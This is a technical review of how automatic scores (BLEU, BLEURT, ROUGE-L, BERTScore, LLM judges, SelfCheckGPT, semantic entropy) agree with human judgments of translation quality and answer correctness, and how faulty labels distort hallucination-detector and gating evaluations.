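The last row is a control that predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it calls every pair a tie. In 2024 that was right about half the time, because raters often found the same number of errors, or none, in both translations. At the segment level, BLEU did no better than this control, BLEURT did 3.5 percentage points better, and the best learned scores did seven or eight points better. At the system level, the differences between the scores are clear. Freitag and colleagues calculated how far apart two translators' average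 BLEURT-20 scores must be for 80 percent confidence that the human ratings also differ significantly. The required gap was 0.021 for English to German, 0.014 for English to Spanish and 0.029 for Japanese to Chinese. These gaps apply to averages over whole test sets, so a developer can learn almost nothing from a difference of 0.02 between two single outputs.

Learned scores also have an advantage at WMT because they appear to overfit the kinds of text it uses. Zouhar and others found this in work on biomedical translations, which Freitag and colleagues describe. The finding agrees with BLEURT's result on WebNLG, where its lead over BERTScore disappeared without new ratings.

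The organizers dropped BLEURT from their baselines in 2025, so it has no result for that year. LLM judges led at the system level, with GPT-4.1 at 0.849. At the segment level the three best scores were YiSi-1, chrF (which counts shared runs of characters) and BERTScore, all older than the learned scores that had won in previous years. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and list as possible causes the deliberately difficult source texts, the longer and fewer passages, and the contest's growth from three language pairs to 16, many of them new. They also tried a different measure at the system level and got nearly the same ranking, so the choice of that measure doesn't explain the result.

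Ties may explain part of why LLM judges did poorly. Raters in most of the 2025 language pairs scored each translation from 0 to 100, where exact ties are rare, and the score of the control that always calls a tie fell from 0.515 to 0.193. LLM judges tend to repeat the same round numbers, which Freitag and colleagues had already used to explain why GEMBA ranked lower in 2024 when compared with ratings on the 100-point scale. Such a judge can still rank translators well on average, but like Bouchard and Chauhan's three-valued judges, it gives a gate few thresholds to choose from. TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 together with the reference, was an exception to the poor results. It reached 0.846 at the system level and 0.549 at the segment level, and had the best overall average.

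More recent evidence favors LLM judges for single segments too. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, compared scores on 24,000 human-rated segments in ten languages. LLM judges were clearly better at ordering pairs of segments than BLEU and XCOMET, a learned score. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on another family of translation models, LLM-based evaluators also clearly beat chrF, COMET-22 and XCOMET in the 2026 WMT contest, where the best system-level agreement was 0.924. The 2026 contest replaced the segment-level measure, so its figures don't compare directly with those for 2025, but the success of word overlap in 2025 now looks more like an exception than a trend.

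The older scores also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference above every machine translation with pairs in which they ranked it in the middle. On the pairs with weaker references, system-level agreement was lower by 0.15 for BLEU and BERTScore and by 0.16 for YiSi-1, but by only 0.04 for COMET-22. Several LLM judges that worked without a reference did better on these pairs, by up to 0.20. Any gate that compares outputs with stored answers is likewise limited by the quality of those answers.

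### Catching the worst translations with a threshold

One experiment by Lavie and colleagues comes close to using the scores to accept or reject translations. They called a translation catastrophic if a rater gave it fewer than 10 points out of 100. For each score and language, they chose the threshold that best separated the catastrophic translations from the rest, and reported the F1. For a human comparison, they used a second person's ratings of the same translations.

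For English to Serbian, where some translators wrote in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, the second rater reached an F1 of 86 percent, GPT-4.1 74, Claude 4 73, BERTScore 50 and BLEU 18. The control, which does not use the translation, reached 8 percent. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the second rater reached 98 percent, and BERTScore and GPT-4.1 both reached 84, only 8 points above the control's 76 percent. Many of the Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, so a rule that rejected every translation would have been right most of the time.

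These figures overstate how well the automatic scores perform, because Lavie and colleagues picked each threshold on the same translations they tested it on. For English to Russian, even the second rater reached only 13 percent, so the two people hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. No threshold on any score could therefore have matched the first rater reliably. It's worth having two people grade the same sample before blaming a gate for such a result.

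## Marking answers true or false by their similarity to a reference answer

Translations vary in quality by degrees, but answers to factual questions are usually right or wrong. Setting a gate's threshold or comparing two signals by AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. Having people mark thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use questions with reference answers and have a program mark each output by its similarity to the reference. The gate runs without a reference, but its threshold and the scores used to compare it with other gates depend on those marks.

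### The TruthfulQA rule

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model trained on web text has read the misconception many times and tends to repeat it. Each question has a list of true reference answers and a list of false ones. The false list is unusual, and it removes the need to pick a threshold. If $T$ is the true list, $F$ the false list and $\text{sim}$ any similarity score, an answer $a$ gets

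$$s(a) = \max_{t \in T}\, \text{sim}(a, t) \;-\; \max_{f \in F}\, \text{sim}(a, f)$$

and counts as true if $s(a)$ is positive, meaning that its closest true reference is closer than its closest false one.

One of the questions is "Where is Walt Disney's body?" The true list includes "Walt Disney's body was cremated after his death" and "Walt Disney's body was interred in Forest Lawn Memorial Park". The false list covers the legends that the body is frozen or lies under Disneyland. Suppose two of its entries are "Walt Disney's body is frozen" and "Walt Disney's body is buried under Disneyland", and similarity is the F1 score over shared single words. The answer "His ashes are buried in Forest Lawn" scores 0.35 against its closest true reference and 0.14 against its closest false one, so the rule correctly marks it true by a margin of 0.21. The answer "Walt Disney's body was frozen after his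 death" shares seven of its eight words with the cremation sentence. It scores 0.88 against that sentence and 0.62 against its closest false reference, so the rule marks the legend true by a margin of 0.26, wider than the margin for the correct answer.

A score that measures meaning should do better here, since "frozen" and "cremated" have very different meanings. To test this, Lin and colleagues marked the answers of 19 combinations of model and prompt themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and counted how often the rule gave the same result. They tried the rule with ROUGE-1, BLEURT, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify an answer to a question as true or false directly, and called this model GPT-judge. Its training set had about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers with human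 verdicts. For the figures below, they tested GPT-judge on families of models whose answers were not in its training set.

| Whose answers | Calling every answer false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| The same, told to be careful | 41.9% | 91.9% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| The same, shown conspiracy theories | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
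| UnifiedQA, largest | 46.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| A person | 6.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |
| Average of the 19 model settings | 61.7% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 89.9% |

The first column is the match rate of a program that calls every answer false, which equals the share of false answers. BLEURT's 90.8 percent on the largest GPT-3 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because that program scores 79.6 percent. On the answers of the model shown conspiracy theories, BLEURT did worse than the program.

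Of the answers in the table, the person's are the most like those of a good current model, since 94 percent of them were true. BLEURT's labels differed from the human verdict on 27.9 percent of them. Only 6 percent were false, so at least 21.9 percent must be true answers that BLEURT marked false, which is nearly a quarter of all the true ones. A gate tuned on such labels would be far too strict with a model that is usually right.

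On average, BLEURT beat ROUGE-1 by less than two points, and the GPT-3 similarity model landed between them at 72.6 percent. Three different ways of measuring similarity gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the rule is the weak part. A misconception and its correction share a topic and often differ by one word, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no list of reference answers covers every true or false statement a model might make. GPT-judge's 16-point lead is real but somewhat overstated, because its training data included every question and its reference answers. It is also only meant for these 817 questions. It did worst, at 79.8 percent, on a prompt that asked for a blog post, and Lin and colleagues note that it tends to misjudge long answers with qualifications.

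They published no match rate for BLEU. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a study of ways to reduce hallucinations, lists BLEU, BLEURT and ROUGE among the scores for TruthfulQA's free-text answers.

### Who still uses the BLEURT version

Research on TruthfulQA still includes BLEURT marks, but rarely as the main result. *No One Size Fits All* gives the formula above but reports results on the multiple-choice version of the test. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) grades free-text answers with an LLM judge, which gets both reference lists and decides which one the answer agrees with. The 2021 method made the same comparison by subtracting similarity scores.

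Two studies of hallucination detectors, *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) and *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), take their main labels from the language model Qwen3-32B. They repeat the test with BLEURT labels and with ROUGE-L labels at a cut-off of 0.3, and conclude that their detectors work whichever labels they use. Both studies compare each answer only with the correct one, without using a list of false answers.

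The TruthfulQA team has itself moved toward multiple choice. Its January 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, presents a new multiple-choice test and explains that many of the references are paraphrases of one another because the team wrote them to match as many free-text answers as possible.

### ROUGE-L below 0.3 as the mark of a hallucination

Most question sets don't list false answers, so researchers score each answer's similarity to the correct one and label it a hallucination if the score is below a cut-off. They then test how well a detector that doesn't see the correct answer predicts these labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the cut-offs used in four earlier studies of hallucination detectors. These were 0.3 or 0.5 for ROUGE-L, and 0.5 or 0.9 for the cosine similarity of sentence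 embeddings.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the rule that an answer is a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score is below 0.3. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labeled every answer both by this rule and with GPT-4o mini, which saw the reference answer. GPT-4o mini could reply "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and a refusal counted as a hallucination.

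To see which labels to believe, they picked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, and three people marked each one. The people agreed well with each other. Against their consensus, the LLM judge reached an F1 of 0.832 at finding hallucinations and ROUGE-L reached 0.565. The published precision, recall and agreement figures fit the following counts, which are easier to interpret:

| Label | Hallucinations flagged, of 70 | Correct answers flagged, of 130 | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
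|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| Flagging everything | 70 | 130 | 0.350 | 0.519 | 0 |

The last row is a calculation for comparison. ROUGE-L missed almost no hallucinations, but it also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, so its F1 is only slightly above that of a program that flags everything. (A sentence in the paper's main text credits ROUGE with high precision, which contradicts its own table and abstract.)

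Kappa, in full Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two markers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them says "hallucination", then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

ROUGE-L's labels matched the human labels on 97 of the 200 answers, or 48.5 percent. Chance agreement would be 40 percent, so its kappa is 0.085/0.6, or about 0.14.

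These figures don't describe ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues built the sample around cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The counts imply that the two disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers, and they can't have disagreed on all of them, since both flagged at least 64 of the 70 hallucinations. When two labels disagree, at least one is wrong, so the selection lowers the scores of both, and probably lowers ROUGE's more. The people sided with the LLM judge in at least 79 percent of the disagreements, and that finding doesn't depend on how many disagreements the sample contained.

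A separate experiment suggests that the selection didn't distort the results much. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people mark each of 450 answers. The kappa between ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and the individual markers was 0.20 or 0.21. An LLM judge reached 0.80 to 0.85, about how well the people agreed with each other.

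### Why correct answers fall below the cut-off

Most of ROUGE's errors come from length. Suppose the reference has $r$ words, and the answer has $c$ words and contains the whole reference in the right order. Recall is 1, precision is $r/c$, and so

$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2r}{r + c}$$

This is at least 0.3 only if $c$ is no more than about 5.7 times $r$. With a one-word reference, a correct five-word answer scores 0.33 and passes, but a correct six-word answer scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model's twelve-word answer, which names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication, scores 0.15. A wrong answer can score higher, as "23 episodes" does with 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", which is enough to pass. Synonyms get no credit, so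 "elevation" scores 0 when the reference is "relief".

Both models had instructions to answer as briefly as possible, but Mistral often didn't follow them. It answered 7.8 percent of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to the ROUGE labels and 39.0 percent according to the judge's labels.

Valjakka and colleagues attribute part of the problem to confusion about what the label means. It can mean that the answer contains something the reference doesn't support, or something false. If the reference is "1813", an answer that correctly adds Jane Austen is a hallucination only in the first sense. Similarity to a short reference inevitably measures something closer to the first sense, but people who read about hallucination rates usually have the second in mind. The first sense may be the right one for document summaries, where the fault to look for is an unsupported addition.

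### The detectors, scored again

The choice of labels greatly changes the detectors' results. Perplexity, the simplest detector, measures how improbable the answer's words are under the model's probabilities, averaged over the answer. Semantic entropy measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. EigenScore and eRank analyze the model's internal activations. The table gives their AUROC on NQ-Open, with the last row showing the result of using only the answer's length.

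| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is the fall in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers, from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value gives about 31 percent. The paper isn't consistent about which value it divides by, since it gives eRank's average fall on Llama as 20.2 percent in one table and 16.7 percent in another. Neither divisor suits AUROC very well, because a useless detector scores 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank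 from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent skill.

The paper also concludes that performance drops steeply "across all methods", which is too strong. For Llama on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels raised perplexity's detection performance from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy's from 0.769 to 0.832. The large losses are mostly in Mistral, which gives longer answers, and in detectors whose scores track answer length, such as EigenScore, whose correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

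With the ROUGE labels, counting tokens beat every detector in the table for both models. The labels largely measured length, so a detector could do well by measuring length too. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one and 0.964 with four. It also rose on the other two question sets, from 0.842 to 0.948 and from 0.843 to 0.919. In the formula above, repetition increases $c$ and leaves $r$ unchanged, so a correct five-word answer falls from 0.33 to 0.18 when it appears twice, and its label flips. The paper doesn't name the detector behind the AUROC figures, which makes the test hard to repeat, but the increases are in the direction the formula implies.

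Length still carries some signal. By the judge's labels, Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison of detectors, however, length was competitive when overlap or embedding scores supplied the labels but came last when an LLM judge did. A new detector should at least outperform answer length before anyone uses it to decide which outputs to trust.

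### Whether a better similarity score fixes the labels

Section 5.4 of *The Illusion of Progress* replaces ROUGE with other scores and measures how well each separates the answers the LLM judge marked correct from the rest. SummaC, which uses an entailment model, and UniEval, a trained evaluator, were both designed to judge generated text such as summaries. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, first with a bare prompt and then with the five examples.

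| Score | Llama, bare | Llama, examples | Mistral, bare | Mistral, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE, the score the paper was written to discredit, came first in three of the four columns, and BERTScore did clearly worse. BLEU came last in all four, probably because references of one or two words contain no long word sequences to match. The table compares the scores with an LLM judge's verdicts, and people would rank the scores somewhat differently, but the result is evidence that embeddings don't automatically give better labels.

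The table also shows that ROUGE orders answers quite well. Much of the damage comes from cutting that order at 0.3. Santilli and colleagues measured the agreement of several scores with their four markers at several cut-offs:

| Label counts an answer as correct if | Kappa with each person |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
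| BERTScore F1 is at least 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SBERT cosine is at least 0.9 | 0 |
| SBERT cosine is at least 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall is 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore is at least 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| An LLM judge says so | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person says so | 0.83–0.86 |

Two cut-offs from earlier studies, 0.5 for ROUGE-L and 0.9 for SBERT, gave no agreement with people beyond chance, because cut-offs that high give nearly every answer the same label. Lowering the cut-off helps somewhat. Valjakka and colleagues tried every cut-off in steps of 0.01 on 900 answers from three small models, all marked by one person. The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07, depending on the model. At cut-offs that low, a single shared word is enough for most answers to pass. When they chose the cut-off on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest, kappa was 0.35 to 0.47 for ROUGE-L.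 BERTScore did about the same, at 0.32 to 0.49, with cut-offs of 0.84 or 0.85.

None of these three studies compared BLEURT with human judgments, so TruthfulQA remains the best evidence on BLEURT labels for question answering. In that paper, BLEURT did only slightly better than word overlap.

LLM judges have a similar fault. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two prompts, one that treats anything the reference doesn't support as a hallucination and one that counts only contradictions and false claims. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, while the human marker flagged 153. GPT-5.4's kappa with the human marker was 0.02, and it rose to 0.62 with the second prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. So a strong model with a careless prompt can produce worse labels than ROUGE-L with a well-chosen cut-off.

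### What wrong labels do to a gate

Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labeled right that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share labeled wrong that are really right. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, a signal whose true AUROC is $A$ will appear to have

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

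With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. Every signal's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best signal still ranks first. Santilli and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the labeling mistakes depend on something the signal also depends on, such as length. Some signals then look better than they are and others look worse, and collecting more answers doesn't correct this.

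Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 30 short and 30 long, and 40 wrong answers, 10 short and 30 long. The labels are correct for short answers but mark every long answer as a hallucination. A developer compares two rules for accepting answers. The first accepts only the short answers. The second uses a signal that is sensitive to truth, and it accepts 25 short right answers, 25 long right answers and 10 wrong ones.

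| Gate | True positive rate, by the labels | False positive rate, by the labels | True positive rate, in fact | False positive rate, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts short answers | 100% | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the better signal | 83% | 50% | 83% | 25% |

Both gates let through a quarter of the wrong answers, and the first also blocks half of the right ones, yet the labels make the first gate look excellent and the second look poor. In a cascade, the first gate would defer 60 questions out of 100 to the large model instead of 40, and the developer would pay for the 20 extra calls without knowing why. Using the same score to gate a cascade and to grade it can cause a similar error.

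Santilli and colleagues give an example of a detector learning a fault in its training labels. They trained two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. One was trained on ROUGE-L labels and the other on an LLM judge's labels. The first probe's scores had a rank correlation with answer length of 0.7 in absolute value, and the second probe's scores had none. The first probe had largely learned to recognize long answers.

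Repeating a test with ROUGE or BLEURT labels is therefore also weaker evidence that a result is robust. If the detector and the labels both respond to length, the result can persist across labels because of that shared bias. Checking against a few hundred answers marked by people is better, and both Santilli and colleagues and Valjakka and colleagues recommend doing this for LLM judges too.

### Where a cheap score is good enough

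Word overlap comes from a time when, as Santilli and colleagues point out, researchers trained each system on the same kind of answers that they tested it on, so its outputs had the same form as the references. Overlap still works much better when outputs have that form. When Janiak and colleagues put five short example answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1 percent by ROUGE and 29.2 percent by the judge, compared with 24.2 and 43.2 percent with the bare prompt. Similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, but the AUROC in the table above also rose, from 0.878 to 0.921. In TruthfulQA, the similarity rule did best, at 94.1 percent for BLEURT, on a prompt that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. More than a third of that model's answers were true but uninformative, and many were probably this stock phrase.

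ROUGE-L recall is the best of the cheap options for names, dates and numbers. Extra words in the answer don't lower it, and a required recall of 1 means that every word of the reference must appear in the right order. This rule accepts the sentence about Jane Austen and rejects "23 episodes". Its kappa was 0.71 to 0.75, not far below the LLM judge's, and it costs almost nothing to run. It also gives the same label every time, whereas a judge's labels can change with the prompt or when its provider updates the model. However, it accepts answers that name several candidates, one of them right, as well as "it was not 1813", and it rejects synonyms.

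Such a score therefore suits a test in which the developer restricts the answer to a set form, such as a year or a product code, and checks that the model complies. Asking for brevity isn't enough, as Mistral's long replies show. When answers are full sentences, AlignScore is an alternative. It uses RoBERTa, a far smaller network than an LLM judge, trained to decide whether one text supports another. On the 450 answers, it agreed with people as well as the judge did. Those answers were to short factual questions in English, so a developer with longer answers or another language would have to measure the agreement again.

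## Agreement among repeated answers from one model

A gate in daily use has no reference answers, so it can instead compare each answer with other answers from the same model. How well this works depends on how reliably the model repeats what it has learned and varies its answers when it is guessing.

### Why repeated answers vary

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use the footballer Lionel Messi to show how these probabilities relate to knowledge. Messi is famous, so a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the program will often pick the wrong one for the John Smith in question.

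A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In ten answers generated at temperature 1, Messi would nearly always be described as a footballer, while John Smith would be described as having several different careers.

The simplest agreement score is the exact match rate, the share of the extra answers that are identical to the first. Suppose the model gives a certain answer with probability $p$ each time. Each of $m$ extra answers then matches it with probability $p$, so the exact match rate is $p$ on average, with a standard error of

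$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If the model repeats its answer with probability $p = 0.5$, the standard error of the agreement rate is 0.50 with one extra answer, 0.22 with five and 0.13 with fifteen. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, so each further answer adds less than the one before. As answers are added, the rate approaches $p$, which is a good guide to the truth only if the model repeats its correct answers more reliably than its mistakes.

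### GPT-3's biographies, sentence by sentence

Manakul and colleagues tested the idea on long texts, where exact matches never happen. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. To avoid very obscure subjects, they chose subjects from the longest fifth of a set of real articles. Human annotators labeled 27.0 percent of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33.1 percent partly false and 39.9 percent entirely made up. Two annotators labeled the same 201 sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 with all three labels and 0.75 when the only question was whether a sentence contained any falsehood.

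GPT-3 wrote a main passage on each subject at temperature 0 and then 20 samples on the same subject at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of checking a sentence of the main passage against the 20 samples. In all five, a high score means the sentence is probably false.

The BERTScore variant looks in each sample for the sentence most similar to the one under test, averages the 20 similarities and subtracts the result from 1. If $r_i$ is the sentence, $s^n_k$ the $k$-th sentence of sample $n$, and $N$ the number of samples, then

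$$S_{\text{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k\ \text{BERTScore}(r_i, s^n_k)$$

The word-count variant pools the main passage and the samples, and counts how often each word occurs. A sentence's score depends only on its rarest word:

$$S_{\text{count}}(i) = \max_j \left(-\log \tilde{p}_{ij}\right)$$

where $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ is the share of all words in the pool that are the same as word $j$ of sentence $i$.

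The entailment variant gives an entailment model a whole sample and the sentence. It ignores the neutral label and turns the model's raw outputs for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$, into a probability of contradiction, which it averages over the samples:

$$S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

The prompting variant uses ChatGPT to judge whether the sample supports the sentence, and scores a yes as 0, a no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5. The last variant generates multiple-choice questions from the sentence and checks whether a question-answering model picks the same options when given the samples.

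Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), shown in the table times 100 for three tasks. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has a chance level equal to the share of positives, so random guessing scores 73 at finding false sentences. The "Entirely false" task is to find made-up sentences after excluding passages that GPT-3 invented from start to finish. The last column gives the rank correlation, times 100, between each method's average score for a passage and the human average.

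| Method | False sentences | Entirely false sentences | Accurate sentences | Ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Word count | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
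| Prompting ChatGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

BERTScore scored lower than a word count on three of the four measures, and 14 points lower on accurate sentences. An invented example suggests why. If the sentence is "Anna Reed was born in Leeds in 1950", each sample might contain the same sentence with a different year. If two years have a cosine of 0.8 and the other seven tokens match perfectly, then precision, recall and F1 are all (7 + 0.8)/8 = 0.975, and the sentence's score is 0.025. If every sample had said 1950, the score would be 0. Ordinary rewording easily changes the score by more than 0.025, so the score can't reliably distinguish a wrong year from a rewording.

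The word count reacts much more strongly. Twenty-one passages of about 185 tokens make a pool of some 3,900. If "1950" occurs once in every passage, its contribution is −log(21/3,900) = 5.2. If it occurs only once, in the main passage, its contribution is 8.3. The score is the largest contribution, so the year determines it. The count has the opposite weakness, because a harmless word such as "renowned" also gets 8.3 if the samples do not use it.

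BERTScore found entirely false sentences better than the word count did (46.0 against 41.0) and about as well as entailment. Annotators gave this label to sentences unrelated to the subject, which have no close counterpart in any sample. Embeddings are good at detecting off-topic sentences but poor at detecting wrong details, which make up most of the errors that readers miss.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, BERTScore's correlation with the human ranking of passages stayed at 55.8, so the samples were not what limited it. The correlation for entailment rose from 73.8 to 80.0.

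Prompting was the most accurate method and required by far the most computation. A passage has eight sentences on average, so checking each against 20 samples takes 160 calls to ChatGPT, on top of generating the samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered its linear correlation with the human scores only from 78.3 to 76.5. Manakul and colleagues consider the entailment variant the most practical compromise. Their results come from one kind of text and from a model that got nearly three quarters of its sentences wrong. A current model makes far fewer mistakes, and AUC-PR for finding false sentences falls when false sentences are rare, so the absolute figures don't carry over, though the ranking of the methods is more likely to.

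### Semantic entropy, worked through

Short answers raise a simpler problem than biographies. Eight answers to "When did the bridge open?" may be right in eight different wordings, and the exact match rate would then be 0. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024, solves this by grouping answers that imply each other, as judged by an entailment model, before it measures their spread. In the version that Bouchard and Chauhan use, the probability $P(C)$ of a group $C$ is the share of answers in it, and

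$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

They turn this into a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its largest possible value, which occurs when all $m + 1$ answers (the original and $m$ extra ones) differ in meaning, and subtracting the result from 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{SE}{\log(m+1)}$$

Suppose four of the eight answers give 1932 in different words, two give 1934 and two give 1923. The three years have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The maximum for eight answers is log 8 = 3, so the confidence is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. Eight answers that all mean 1932 would give a confidence of 1, and eight different years would give 0.

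The 0.5 is a score for the question, so all eight answers get it, including the 1923 answers. An agreement score that counts how many other answers agree with a given answer is higher for a 1932 answer (three of the other seven, or 0.43) than for a 1923 answer (one of seven, or 0.14). A developer who uses semantic entropy to decide whether to show an answer should therefore also pick that answer from the largest group. Bouchard and Chauhan's software has a setting that returns the response with the least uncertainty instead of the original one.

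Grouping answers only when each implies the other can separate answers that are both true. "It opened in March 1932" implies "it opened in 1932", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two go into different groups. A model that varies how much detail it gives will therefore look less certain than it is.

### Five agreement measures on the same answers

Bouchard and Chauhan, of the health-care company CVS Health, make the most direct comparison of similarity with entailment. They published their measures as a free Python library, uqlm. The first version of their study (April 2025) used answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the fourth (November 2025) added GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

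Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, and gave 15 further answers per question at temperature 1. GSM8K and SVAMP questions have numerical answers, CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple choice, and PopQA and NQ-Open have factual questions answered in free text. The agreement measures were the exact match rate, BERTScore, the cosine of sentence embeddings, non-contradiction and semantic entropy. The last two use an entailment model. The study also covers measures that use the model's token probabilities, LLM judges, and a weighted average of all the measures, with weights tuned on graded answers.

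In the first version, an entailment-based measure had the highest F1 of the agreement measures on all six question sets for Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers. The result was slightly weaker in the later version, which covers four models and 24 combinations of model and question set. An entailment-based measure was the best of the five in 18 combinations by AUROC and in 19 by F1. In the others, a measure that needs much less computation sometimes did best. Exact match rate had the highest F1 of all the methods for Gemini 1.0 Pro on NQ-Open, and cosine similarity had the highest AUROC for GPT-3.5 on PopQA, at 0.72, above even the tuned average.

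Counts of wins don't show the margins, which were small in at least one case. For GPT-4o on CSQA, all five agreement measures had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80 with 15 extra answers, and between 0.54 and 0.57 with one. Generating more answers helped about four times as much in that case as choosing the best measure over the worst. The gains shrank as the number of answers grew, as the standard error implies. BERTScore was the exception, since it didn't improve with more answers in seven of the 24 combinations. Bouchard and Chauhan suspect that its token-by-token comparison is the reason.

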